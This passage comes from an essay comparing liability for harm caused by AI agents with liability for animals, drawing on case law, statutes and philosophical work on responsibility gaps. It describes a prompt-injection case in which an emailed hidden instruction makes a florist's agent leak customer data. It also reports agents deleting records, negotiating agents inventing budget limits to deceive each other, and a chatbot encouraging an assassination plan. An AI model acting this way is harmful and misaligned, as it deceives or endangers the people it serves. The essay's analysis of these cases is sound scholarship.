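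Legislators could address the incentive directly. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that harms someone after failing to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the risk, or that never hired independent experts to investigate that kind of risk. He also suggests penalising a developer after a catastrophe for omitting a precaution that a comparable company had taken. He doubts that these measures would adequately offset the incentives that liability creates, especially for the most advanced models, whose potential harms could bankrupt a developer. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their models and give independent bodies the power to check. California and New York already require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety protocols against some catastrophic behaviour. A duty to test before anyone gets hurt has a further advantage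 over constructive knowledge, because a court does not have to decide years later what a reasonable developer would have looked for.

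## Who had control over the system

Knowing about a danger is most useful to someone who can act on it. With a dog, that is usually the keeper, who holds the lead and mends the fence. Most AI systems have no single person in that position. The strongest objection to the animal comparison is also about control. People seem to have far more control over a machine they built than over an animal they only trained.

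### Making a robot and training a dog

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio made this objection in a 2018 paper, which Danaher quotes at length in *Are robots like animals?*. They agree that the people behind robots should be liable for the harm robots do, but they don't base this on a comparison with animals. An animal's owner trains a creature that nobody designed, whereas people create the whole robot. People understand its circuits, and a team of coders wrote its instructions. Even a robot that learns depends on people to set it up and train it. Johnson and Verdicchio would therefore treat robots simply as "manufactured products with some degree of unpredictability".

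Whether an AI system is compared to a product or an animal affects who pays for the harm it causes. Suppose a florist's email agent sends a customer's address to a stranger. The customer will first seek compensation from the company that made the agent if it is treated like a faulty product, but from the florist if it is treated like a dog.

Danaher doubts that the distinction between natural and artificial things matters much. Breeders have shaped domestic animals for many generations, and engineers also work with materials and techniques they inherited from others. Balogh (2019) answers a similar point in *Probing Networked Agency*, arguing that breeders and trainers work on a nature that existed before them and that they can never entirely remove, while a machine has only the nature people give it.

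The way developers train language models makes Balogh's contrast less sharp. A model first learns from an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people outside the company, and picks up habits that nobody selected. But a developer has much more influence than a breeder, because it chooses the text and then trains the model further towards the behaviour it wants. Anthropic has written a constitution for its Claude models, which Weinstock describes in the Harvard Gazette as an attempt to give them a baseline morality. A breeder can't write down a temperament and train a litter to match it. So Danaher is right that the difference is one of degree, but it is large enough to help Johnson and Verdicchio's argument.

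Danaher also denies that makers fully understand their robots, because teams assemble them from existing parts and some of the software is opaque even to experts. This reply is still convincing, and a worked example in Pearson's *Whodunit?*, a law student's article on AI liability, helps to show why. A network with a single unit predicts whether a customer will buy a sports car that scores 8 for performance, 10 for style and 4 for reliability. The unit multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 150, and it predicts a sale if the total is above zero. With weights of 6, 10 and 2, the total is 48 + 100 + 8 − 150 = 6, but the customer does not buy the car. Training then changes the weights, perhaps to 1, 10 and 8. The total becomes 8 + 100 + 32 − 150 = −10, so the network correctly predicts no sale.

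The trainer supplied the fact that the customer walked away, and the training procedure calculated the weights. Anyone can see that reliability now counts for more when there are only three weights, but researchers cannot fully explain what the parts of a network with hundreds of billions of weights do. Coders wrote the training program and the software around the model, as Johnson and Verdicchio say, but they did not write what the model learned.

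Developers' limited understanding of their systems does not necessarily make them less responsible. Danaher points out that scientists have mapped the nerve circuits of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and nobody holds them responsible for what the worms do. Knowledge without control does not create responsibility, but people who have control remain responsible even when they lack knowledge. A company that sells a system it only partly understands chose to sell it and could have tested it for longer.

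Danaher's most interesting reply draws on the work of the neuroscientist José Delgado, who implanted electrodes in a bull's brain and used a radio control to stop it charging at him. The law could require owners to fit similar devices to their dogs, and Danaher thinks cruelty is the main reason it does not. If so, how much control we expect from a keeper depends partly on what we owe the animal, and the same question could arise about what we owe machines.

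Developers already treat AI models in ways that nobody would treat a dog, putting the same model through thousands of staged temptations, examining its internal activity and retraining it when they dislike the result. If these systems cannot suffer, a developer has fewer excuses than an animal's keeper for not using a form of control, which again supports Johnson and Verdicchio's argument. If some of them can suffer, some kinds of testing and retraining might be wrong, but many everyday precautions, such as keeping a backup or not giving the system a payment card, would still be acceptable because they are no crueller than keeping a dog on a lead.

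The objection is therefore strong against treating a developer as a mere keeper, but weak against comparing the florist to one. The florist did not design or train the agent. Its tendencies were already in place when it arrived, and the florist decided what work to give it, much like someone who buys a grown dog.

### Finding the counterpart of the keeper

A farmer has nearly all the control that anyone has over his dog, whereas several people and companies share control over an AI system. To find who corresponds to the dog's keeper, one can ask who could have done each of five things: choose the system's tendencies, give it tools and permissions, watch it at work, correct every copy at once, and stop it. The table gives typical answers, though contracts and technical arrangements can change them.

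| Kind of control | Developer | Deployer | User | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose its tendencies | Yes, through training | Partly, by choosing a model and writing its standing instructions | Slightly, through the wording of a task | No, but may exploit them |
| Give it tools and permissions | Decides which tools the system can use at all | Usually | Often, for example by connecting an email account | Only by theft or trickery |
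| Watch it at work | Yes, if it runs the model on its own servers | Yes, if it keeps logs | Sometimes | No |
| Correct every copy | Yes, unless people have downloaded the model | Only the copies in its own service | No | No |
| Stop it | Yes, if it can cut off access | Yes, within its own service | Usually, for the user's own task | No |

Control matters only in relation to a particular harm, so it is best to start from the harm and work backwards. In the case of the storage agent that deleted a client's tax records, if the company had told the agent to leave client folders alone, and it ignored similar instructions in other offices too, the developer had the control that mattered most. If nobody had given such an instruction, and the company had let the agent delete any file without keeping a backup, the company had that control. If the company had forbidden staff to use the agent on client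 files, and an employee connected it to them anyway, the employee created the danger, although an employer often has to pay for an employee's carelessness. More than one of these can be true, just as an animal can have several keepers.

Two parties may both have been able to prevent the harm, but one much more easily than the other. Suppose 10,000 companies use a model with the same fault. Guarding against it would cost each company $2,000, or $20 million in total, while the developer could correct the model for $1 million. The developer should make the correction. If the danger comes from one company's unusual permissions, that company is better placed to prevent the harm, because it can change a setting in minutes and the developer may not know about those permissions.

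Control that somebody gave up or neglected should count too. A deployer that switched off its logs can't excuse itself by saying it was unable to watch the agent, just as a dog owner can't excuse himself by saying he left the lead at home. But a power that nobody could have used in time should count for little. A stop button would not have saved the tax records if the agent had deleted them in the second before anyone looked at the screen.

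### Why breeders seldom pay for bites

A dog's breeder or seller usually has none of this control by the time the dog bites someone. One example is *Blaha v. Stuard* (2002), a South Dakota Supreme Court case. In December 1998, Chad Blaha paid Gary and Anna Stuard $50 for a five-year-old Labrador as a Christmas present for his father. The Stuards mentioned that the dog had once jumped up on one of their children and was protective of their porch. Nine days after the sale, it bit Chad's sister Jessica.

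The court ruled for the Stuards, the sellers. The American rule on negligence with animals applies to a person who "possesses or harbors" the animal, and the court knew of no authority for extending it to a seller. Sellers have a duty to give correct information, and the Stuards had passed on what they knew. The court also refused to apply product liability, because living creatures keep developing and so "have no fixed nature". One judge agreed with the result but added that a former owner of a dangerous animal should be liable for negligence.

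The Stuards were private sellers, not breeders, but a breeder who has handed over a puppy no longer possesses it either. Breeders may still be liable, because American courts disagree about whether animals can be products. A New York court treated a diseased hamster as a product. Parent argues in *Every Dog Can Have Its Day* that every state should treat pets as products, and lists improper breeding and training among the causes of serious injuries.

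Most of the reasons that protected the Stuards apply less strongly to an AI developer. What a model has learned does not usually change after release unless somebody retrains it, so its nature is more fixed than a Labrador's, even though its behaviour varies with its instructions and surroundings. Many developers also never hand their models over, so when the florist's agent answers an email, the model may be running on computers that its developer controls. The developer can then monitor how people use the model, replace it overnight or withdraw it, whereas a breeder usually loses control of a puppy after selling it.

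A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is much more like the Stuards, since it cannot watch, correct or recall the copies. But it gave up control deliberately, and it knew more about the model than anyone who downloaded it. The separate opinion in *Blaha* seems to fit here. The developer should not be liable just for having once had the model, but it may be liable if it was careless to release it in that state.

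The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also treats control after release as important. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks an application's developer is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has sent out updates to address risks of harm. The Taskforce cites a 2023 case about cryptocurrency software, in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that developers who actively updated the code owed duties to the owners of allegedly stolen cryptocurrency.

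A&O Shearman note that developers have an incentive to leave faults alone, because doing so might avoid the duty. They expect the fear of causing more harm, and so facing more claims, to outweigh this incentive. That is probably right for a large company with a reputation to protect. The incentive would disappear if the duty depended on whether the developer *could* have corrected the fault, regardless of whether it had ever issued an update.

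### Duties along the supply chain

Often one company trains a foundation model, another turns it into an application, and a third uses the application to serve customers. The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes among these companies, but a contract between two companies does not usually decide what either owes to anyone else. English law would mostly rely on negligence to decide that.

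According to Freshfields, the Taskforce expects liability for foreseeable harm to fall more often on careless users and on developers of narrow applications than on developers of foundation models. In the Taskforce's example, the developer of a tool that helps radiologists read scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful mistakes that radiologists would struggle to notice. The radiologist owes patients a duty whether or not they use the tool.

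According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks a professional is likely to breach that duty by not investigating whether a system suits the task, especially if the system is new or comes from an untested supplier. Failing to oversee the system's output is also likely to be negligent, and so is putting a client's secrets into an insecure system. These are all failures to use control that the professional had.

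Sometimes a party must pay without having been careless. A hospital cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. If a diagnostic tool from another company harms a patient, the NHS trust that runs the hospital could be liable even after taking every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer. The trust's position is quite close to that of a keeper under the Animals Act, because the patient claims from the body in charge and leaves it to pursue whoever was at fault.

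The victim's own control also matters. A court can reduce the damages of a person who was partly at fault, but it can never reject the claim entirely on that ground. Pinsent Masons quote two of the Taskforce's examples of such fault, which are ignoring the instructions or warnings that come with a system and doing nothing when errors first appear.

A&O Shearman describe application developers as the "squeezed middle" because they may be liable to customers without being able to pass the cost up to the company that trained the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent AI agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. An application developer with three possible suppliers probably can't insist on generous terms. This concentration also gives the companies that train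 those models an unusual power to correct faults across the whole market.

The index also shows why it may be hard for a deployer to investigate an agent properly. Of 240 entries about safety, 135 had no public information, and only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Staufer and colleagues relied mainly on public material, so a large customer might learn more by asking. But when they invited every company to correct its entry, only four replied with substantive comments. A court should be slow to blame a small deployer for not finding information that the developer kept private, but a deployer who knows that the information is missing can still decide not to give the agent anything valuable.

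### Pearson's shield for users

Pearson would go further and protect most users from negligence claims altogether. His example is an elderly blogger who relies on an AI system to collect stories, perhaps without realising it. The system produces a false and scandalous story about a real person, the blogger publishes it, and the person sues. Under Pearson's *negligence shield*, the blogger would be liable only if reckless, meaning that the blogger had thought of the possibility of such harm and ignored it.

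A claimant could defeat the shield by proving that the user had expertise in AI, that the same model had already done something similar under this user's supervision, or that the user had deliberately chosen a system obviously designed to be dangerous. The second condition is Pearson's version of the known-propensity rule for dogs. If the shield holds, the company that brought the model to market would be liable for the user's careless mistakes, but not for malicious use.

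Pearson's main reason is that AI is new, opaque and difficult to understand, so ordinary users may not recognise when it is going wrong. He would make the company pay instead because it can avoid such accidents more easily. The company knows roughly which requests cause trouble and can block them. A user who knows nothing about the system and fears a lawsuit can only avoid anything that looks risky, including many harmless uses. Both arguments are persuasive for faults in what the model has learned, which no user can correct.

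These arguments are less persuasive about the permissions a user grants. Pearson mostly has chatbots and image generators in mind, and remarks that an AI model won't break out of a computer and attack the neighbour's toddler, "at least, not yet". Someone who gives an agent a payment card has created a danger that the developer did not choose. The system's opacity matters little here, because a user can withhold the card without understanding neural networks, just as a dog's owner can shut a gate without understanding the dog's brain.

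The exceptions also cause problems. A user loses the shield by having technical training and keeps it by avoiding learning anything, so Lord Scott's complaint about novice animal keepers applies here. Pearson also suggests that a company could require new users to complete a tutorial, which would teach them enough to lose the shield. Pearson sees this as an advantage because companies would have to explain the weaknesses of their products. But if a short tutorial were enough, every company would provide one, and the elderly blogger would be liable again after clicking through it.

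Pearson finds some judicial support for the shield in *United States v. Cohen* (2024), in which a court filing cited cases that Google's Bard chatbot had invented. The judge called this "perhaps even grossly negligent" but imposed no sanctions because the lawyer had acted in good faith. The support is weak because the decision concerned punishing a lawyer rather than compensating someone for an injury.

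British law on self-driving cars gives users a narrower shield with a better basis. The policy group interface explains that under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the "user-in-charge" is not criminally liable for how the car behaves while it is driving itself. The manufacturer or software developer answers for offences that result from its driving. The Act concerns criminal liability, so it does not decide who compensates a victim, but it protects people while they are not in control, regardless of how much they know about cars. A shield for users of AI agents could work the same way, covering faults in the model but not the user's own choices about what the agent could access.

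### California's law on autonomous acts

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, put the most modest form of the animal comparison into law without mentioning animals. It added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

Under the rule, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The text refers only to "a defendant", so the rule also applies to a private person who uses an agent at home, although EPIC describes the law as applying to businesses.

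AB 316 leaves other defences available. A defendant may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that another person or company was at fault. The statute does not create strict liability, so the client with the missing tax records would still have to prove negligence, or whatever else the claim required.

In that case, the company could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that the agent never touched the records, that nobody could have expected a storage agent to do such a thing, or that the developer knew of the fault and kept quiet. If the client sued the developer too, the developer could reply that the company had given the agent far too much access. AB 316 therefore does not specify who the keeper is, and control becomes an issue again when the defendants argue about each other's fault.

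Some defendants will probably try to present the forbidden defence as a permitted one. Arguing that a system's behaviour was unforeseeable because the system is autonomous comes very close to arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Evidence about foreseeability should concern what a careful person would have expected of this system in this job, and the system's autonomy alone does not establish that.

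### When an outsider manipulates the system

Suppose a boy pokes a dog with a stick. If the dog bites the boy, the keeper has a good defence under the Animals Act, which excuses keepers when the damage was wholly the victim's fault. If the dog bites a passing cyclist instead, the boy's behaviour does not excuse the keeper, because the cyclist did nothing wrong, though the cyclist must still meet the ordinary conditions for strict liability.

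People who manipulate AI agents are seldom the ones harmed. An outsider might send the florist an email with a hidden instruction to forward the customer list to another address. If the agent treats this as part of its task, the customers are the victims, as the cyclist was. They can sue the outsider, but finding that person may be impossible.

The Taskforce compares AI developers and deployers with knife manufacturers, and considers them unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses their AI. It makes exceptions where the AI was obviously dangerous, or where the defendant had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The more general the system's purposes, the more extreme the facts would have to be to establish liability. A&O Shearman doubts that the comparison is as strong as the Taskforce suggests, because misuse of an AI model can do far more serious and widespread harm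 than misuse of a knife.

American law may be equally lenient with developers. An essay in the magazine Noema argues that a developer that has done the standard training and testing is unlikely to be liable if someone gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge scam. According to the essay, this would probably be true even if the company's engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

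The comparison with a knife works best when a criminal uses an AI system as a tool, because the criminal chooses the harm, picks the victims and operates the system. It works badly for the florist's agent, which was doing legitimate work for an honest owner when a stranger interfered. Unlike a knife, an agent may follow a stranger's emailed instructions to harm its owner's customers. This tendency is like a dog's tendency to bite when teased, and the comparison with animals is better here because it directs attention to the people who knew of the tendency and could have guarded against it.

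Suppose an outsider emails commands to a florist's AI agent, and the agent sends customer data to a new address. The developer could have guarded against this by training the model to ignore commands in incoming mail. Whoever set up the agent could have required the florist's approval before it sent customer data to a new address. The outsider's wrongdoing should not excuse either of them if the precaution they failed to take was meant to stop this kind of trick. Similarly, a kennel that leaves its gate unlocked beside a school should not be excused because a child opened it. But if the developer and the deployer had both taken sensible precautions and the outsider found a method that nobody had thought of, the outsider's act should normally relieve them of liability for negligence.

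### Agents without an owner

Most AI agents that seem to have no owner once had one, as most stray dogs did, because somebody started them. If the law treats that person as still the keeper, as the Animals Act does for animals, the victim's problem is identifying that person.

Weinstock proposes a digital collar as a remedy. He compares this to a story in which wolves became dogs by waiting at the edge of the village and behaving well enough for people to feed them. Websites would only have to refuse untagged agents anything worth having, such as account access or the ability to buy, without having to catch them.

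Tagging works only if the tag leads to a person or company that a court can reach. A tag that names a shell company with no money is like a dog collar with a false telephone number. Tags also have to be hard to forge or steal, or criminals will run their agents under other people's names. Because an agent can start other agents, each new one would have to carry the tag of the agent that created it. Every agent in a chain would then lead back to the same person, which would remove much of the difficulty with Weinstock's layers of agents.

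An agent's tag could work like a car number plate, without revealing to every website who is behind every visit. A passer-by can write down a plate number, but only certain bodies can look up the keeper. The tag could similarly be a number in a register, and a court could order the registrar to match it to a name.

Current practice is far from this. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index do not, by default, even disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. An agent that passes for a person can get by without a collar, so a site enforcing the rule would also have to tell people and agents apart. Tags also don't help victims when an agent causes harm somewhere that nobody checks for them.

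For now, the most useful question about a stray AI agent may be who can stop it. Every agent runs on somebody's computer. A company that rents out computers may not know what its customers' agents are doing, and it would be unfair to treat it as the keeper of all of them. Its position changes once a victim has reported a particular agent and the company has confirmed the problem, because it can switch the agent off and probably has the payer's details. Under the Animals Act, a person who takes in an animal only to prevent damage or return it to its owner does not become its keeper just by doing so. A similar rule would let a hosting company isolate a stray agent and look for its owner without becoming liable for what the agent had already done.

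## Who, if anyone, deserves blame

When people ask who is responsible for an accident, they can mean who caused the harm, who owes compensation, or who deserves blame. The answers are often the same. A man who throws a brick through a window caused the damage, owes the price of the glass and deserves blame. With animals the answers often differ. The camel in *McQuaker* caused the visitor's injury, but nobody owed him compensation. The Henleys owed Mirvahedy compensation although they had not been careless. A man who lets a savage dog loose in a playground deserves blame even if the playground turns out to be empty and he owes no compensation.

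Blaming people means holding what they did against them, by resenting it, criticising them or sometimes punishing them. An insurer can pay the damages a company owes but cannot take on the company's blame.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* arises when an autonomous system causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for responsibility. The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). One of his examples is an improved version of AIBO, Sony's robot pet, which experiments with its own way of walking. It finds that galloping saves its battery, gallops around the flat and injures a small child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

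The argument has five premises:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only if they had enough control over what happened. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the operating manual passes control to the operator. If someone burns a house down with a normal candle, that person is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
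3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, partly in response to surroundings that its manufacturer never sees. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine closely enough to step in. It may work too fast, know more than its operator, or do its job where no expert is available, like a system that diagnoses lung cancer in a remote area.
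5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that there is a growing class of harmful acts for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

The premise about learning fits some systems better than others. Matthias's best examples are systems that never stop learning, such as the lifts in a 90-storey tower that adapt to a week-long conference on the 34th floor. Most AI models stop learning when their developer finishes training them, so the developer can spend months testing the same model it will release. The developer still cannot foresee everything the model will do, but it has more control than the maker of the lifts.

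Matthias also considers the reply that manufacturers can predict their machines' behaviour statistically. He dismisses it in a footnote, arguing that knowing how well 97% of lifts perform does not rule out errors. This seems too quick. A driver who races past a school does not know which child he will hit, or whether he will hit one at all, but he knows enough about the odds to deserve blame. Similarly, the deployer in the earlier example cannot predict any particular harmful act, but it should expect about 200 in 2 million tasks, and that knowledge matters to blame.

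### Payment without blame

Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, including liability to pay. The law on animals separates them, so it is a good test of his argument. Suppose Matthias's robot pet were a real dog that galloped around a flat in Germany and injured a visitor's child. The keeper would have to pay under section 833 of the Civil Code, even if he had taken every care and the dog had never done such a thing before. Few people would call that unjust, but many would object if the neighbours called him a bad owner.

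Matthias's first premise is therefore false if "responsible" means liable to pay, but plausible if it means deserving blame. A legislature can close the gap in compensation by making somebody pay regardless of fault, as legislatures have done for animals, but this does not close the gap in blame, because a statute cannot change whether that person was careful.

A lack of blame is not always a problem. Matthias himself describes a NASA technician who loses a Mars vehicle in a hole while steering it through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Most people would call this an accident, and would probably say the same of a well-kept horse that bolts.

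With an AI agent, the harm may look more like a crime than an accident. The pyramid scheme in Krook's example is one a human fraudster might have set up, so it seems that there must be a wrongdoer. Danaher calls the resulting problem the *retribution gap*. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* that people look for a culprit who deserves punishment, but an AI system is not a suitable one.

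### Blame for the decision to release

One reply to Matthias is that choosing to deploy a system makes people responsible for it, even if they neither understand nor control it. Lima and colleagues report this argument from the scholar Henrik Skaug Sætra. On this view, whoever chose to sell families a robot pet that changes its own way of moving is responsible for its galloping, even though nobody chose that the robot should gallop.

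Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. The decision to sell the lifts is a different point if the question is who deserves blame for leaving an executive stranded on the 34th floor, but it is highly relevant to whether anyone deserves blame at all.

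Gervais and Nay make a legal version of the reply in *The Phantom Agent* (2026). They rely on *recklessness*, which the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft statute, defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A reckless person need not want the harm or know how it will happen. A company that releases a powerful system into a high-risk field without adequate safeguards could therefore be reckless, even if nobody there foresaw what the system would do.

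Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to find out what companies can be expected to know. In the first, they gave AI agents a task and introduced a series of failures. In 50 trials, no agent drifted from its goal, and the agents hardly ever just repeated a command that had failed. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They consistently misled each other, for example by inventing budget limits, although nobody had told them to. These were controlled tests that do not represent every system. But a company that knows of such results and uses an agent to negotiate has little excuse for being surprised when the agent lies. Refusing to test would not protect a company either, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

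Releasing a system one knows to be unpredictable is blameworthy only if the risk is also unjustifiable. That depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, what the system is for, and which precautions were available. People who keep horses know that the animals may do something unexpected, but that knowledge alone does not make keeping a horse wrong. Similarly, a florist who lets an agent draft emails, and reads them before they go out, takes a small risk for a good reason. Letting the same agent move strangers' savings without anyone's approval would be much harder to justify.

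People who deserve blame for releasing an AI system do not necessarily deserve blame for everything it does. If a company recklessly releases an agent that defrauds a customer, the company has been reckless but has not committed fraud, just as leaving a dangerous dog loose is different from setting it on somebody. If two companies release the same agent equally carelessly and, by chance, only one release hurts anyone, only that company owes compensation. But both took the same risk, so it is hard to see why one should deserve much more blame.

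This reply implies that in some cases nobody is to blame. That is probably right if the developer tested the system thoroughly, the deployer kept backups and limited the system's permissions, and the system still did harm of a kind that no one had reason to expect.

Often, though, several people deserve some blame. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, accepts that AI creates a serious challenge but describes it as an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. In the case of the storage agent, the developer, the manager who decided against backups and an employee who broke the rules may all have been careless. Krook discusses the related problem of "many hands", in which so many people contributed to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. Each person's share of the blame still depends on what that person did, and does not vanish because others were careless too. These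 cases can look like responsibility gaps because everyone can point to someone else.

### Why criminal law often finds nobody guilty

Most serious crimes require both a criminal act and a guilty mind, such as an intention to deceive. In Krook's example of a pyramid scheme, the agent carries out the fraud, but in law it is not a person and has no mind. The user and the developer intended no fraud, and the people the agent hires may not know what they are helping with.

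Courts have long dealt with criminals who use innocent people to commit crimes. Krook cites *Saunders & Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The wife was not guilty because she did not know about the poison, but the husband was guilty of murder even though he had not given the child the apple himself. In such cases, courts blame the person with the criminal plan rather than the innocent helper. If an AI agent made the plan and innocent people carried it out, nobody involved has a guilty mind.

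In each of five scenarios, Krook considers the liability of the user, the AI agent, the developer and the people hired to help. Of the 20 outcomes, Krook counts one in which a party is clearly guilty, ten that depend on what somebody knew, intended or neglected, and nine in which the party is not liable. This count makes the gap in liability look larger than it is. Five of the nine outcomes are for the AI agent, which the law cannot convict in any scenario. A sixth is for a user who escapes liability only because nobody can identify them, which is a problem of detection. The pyramid scheme scenario shows the clearest gap.

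A company might deserve blame even if none of its employees had a guilty mind. Krook describes an Australian approach called *systems intentionality*, which looks for a company's state of mind in its policies and ways of working. Under this approach, a developer with a poor safety culture and no proper testing could count as reckless, even if each employee saw only a small part of the work. Krook thinks applying this to AI would require changes to the law.

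Gervais and Nay suggest carefully limited *endangerment offences*, which would make it a crime to create an unjustifiable risk by deploying an AI system, whether or not any harm followed. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anybody intended what the system did. But Gervais and Nay warn that stretching the idea of a guilty mind too far could damage the credibility of criminal law, and they do not think every harm involving AI should lead to prosecution.

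### From animal trials to AI systems

It is a mistake to blame an AI system, even when no person is guilty. Medieval courts sometimes made the same mistake with animals. In 1457 a court at Savigny, in Burgundy, condemned a sow to death for killing a five-year-old boy. It did not convict her six piglets, because there was no proof that they had taken part. The court was careful about the evidence, but it made no sense to ask whether a pig had broken the law. Darling warns that proposals to hold robots responsible repeat the courts' mistake.

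The comparison with animals is weakest on the question of blame. A sow cannot understand that the law forbids killing, whereas current AI systems can follow instructions in ordinary language and state reasons for what they do. A user can tell an agent that the law forbids it to enter other people's accounts and, if it does so anyway, ask it why. Matthias describes a responsible person as, among other things, someone who can explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, and an AI system can at least produce an explanation of this kind. Krook discusses a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should be legally required to obey the law, because they can in some sense understand it.

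Because AI systems use language, they can also do harm in ways that no animal can. Krook recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise," and encouraged him when he doubted that he could do it. He was later arrested with a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. Krook thinks a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

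Mythos 5 often reasoned that its victims were simulated. A person who reasoned this way might be making excuses, and would deserve blame for it. It is much less clear whether the model's stated reasons affect its behaviour in the same way, since stating a reason is different from acting on it.

A dog is a poor guide to whether an AI system could deserve blame. Dogs don't deserve blame because they cannot understand laws, but an AI system may understand a law and still break it. Anyone who thinks the system does not deserve blame in that case needs a different explanation.

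### The comparison with psychopaths

AI systems might not deserve blame because they have no moral feelings. In *All AIs are Psychopaths*, Nerantzi (2025) tests this idea by comparing them with a type of psychopath who lacks guilt, remorse and empathy but plans and reasons well. Both can talk about emotions they do not feel and pursue a goal effectively without caring who gets hurt.

Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths deserve blame. Some argue that a person needs feelings such as compassion to grasp why hurting others is wrong, so it is unfair to blame someone who has never had them. Others, following T. M. Scanlon, reply that a psychopath is rational enough to answer for his actions. If he sees no reason against injuring someone, he has in effect decided that the injury does not matter, and the victim can fairly hold that against him. Criminal law generally treats psychopaths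 as responsible for their crimes.

If a lack of moral feeling excuses an AI system, it should apparently excuse psychopaths too. But if it does not excuse psychopaths, it cannot be the whole reason for excusing the AI system. Nerantzi still does not conclude that AI systems are responsible, because psychopaths are conscious, can suffer and can reconsider their own goals, whereas there is not enough evidence that AI systems are conscious or can suffer.

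Krook also calls AI agents psychopaths, but uses the comparison to argue that punishing them would be futile because they feel no guilt. This is not very convincing, since courts do punish psychopaths, and prison keeps them away from victims whether or not they are sorry. Krook's better argument is that it is unclear what a court would punish. If it banned one copy of an agent, the user could start another, and if it banned the whole model, it would also stop every copy that had done nothing wrong. The developer could retrain the model, but that is more like repairing a machine than punishing a criminal, and it requires no proof of guilt.

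Lawyers can often avoid the question of who deserves blame. Gervais and Nay argue that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or company behind it without making the system a legal person. If a firm authorises an AI agent to negotiate and the agent makes a bad deal, the deal binds the firm, much as a human negotiator's would. Gervais and Nay deny that this treats the system as a person under another name, because attribution can apply for one legal purpose and not another, leaves a human or company responsible, and gives the system no rights.

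Their reply works well for contracts and compensation. It is less useful for deciding blame, because a company does not acquire a guilty mind just because the law treats an agent's act as the company's own. This is presumably why Gervais and Nay turn to recklessness when they discuss crime. But even if AI systems did deserve blame, the people behind them would not necessarily deserve less, just as a burglar's guilt does not excuse the person who hired him.

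### How people assign blame in experiments

Ordinary people seem more willing than lawyers to blame machines. Lima and colleagues gave each of 3,315 US residents a medical or military story in which an AI program, a robot or a human did something harmful. The agent was either fully autonomous or supervised by a human. Participants rated the agent on four-point scales, which appear to run from 0 to 3.

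| Average rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserved punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of what it was doing | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted to punish the machines less than the humans, but still considerably, even though they thought the machines were barely aware of their actions. They also doubted that punishing a machine would achieve retribution or deterrence, which scored −0.89 and −0.75 on a five-point scale with zero in the middle. Only reform had a positive score, at 0.55, so some participants may have understood "punishment" partly as correcting the machine. A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to be demographically representative, gave similar results.

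Participants also held the people and companies involved with the machine responsible. If the machine was fully autonomous, they blamed its supervisor less but others, such as its manufacturer, more. The excuse that a system acted on its own may therefore lead the public to blame one defendant less and another more.

Punishing a machine may not satisfy people. Eng and Yam found in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* that people punish machines for wrongdoing but get less of a sense of justice from it than from punishing humans.

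In the first study in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the system an average of 78.4 for blame and the user 45. They also thought the system was better able to foresee the outcome, rating it 67.9 and the user 38.1.

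A second study, with about 160 people in three groups, varied who had made the decisions.

| Who decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and told the system to hack | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal and the system chose to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The system chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The choice to hack greatly affected blame, but once the system had made that choice, it hardly mattered who had set the goal. Users received an average blame score of 49.4 even when the system had chosen everything, perhaps because participants thought users should not have trusted it. The system received 47.4 for following a criminal's orders, which suggests that many participants did not see it as a mere tool.

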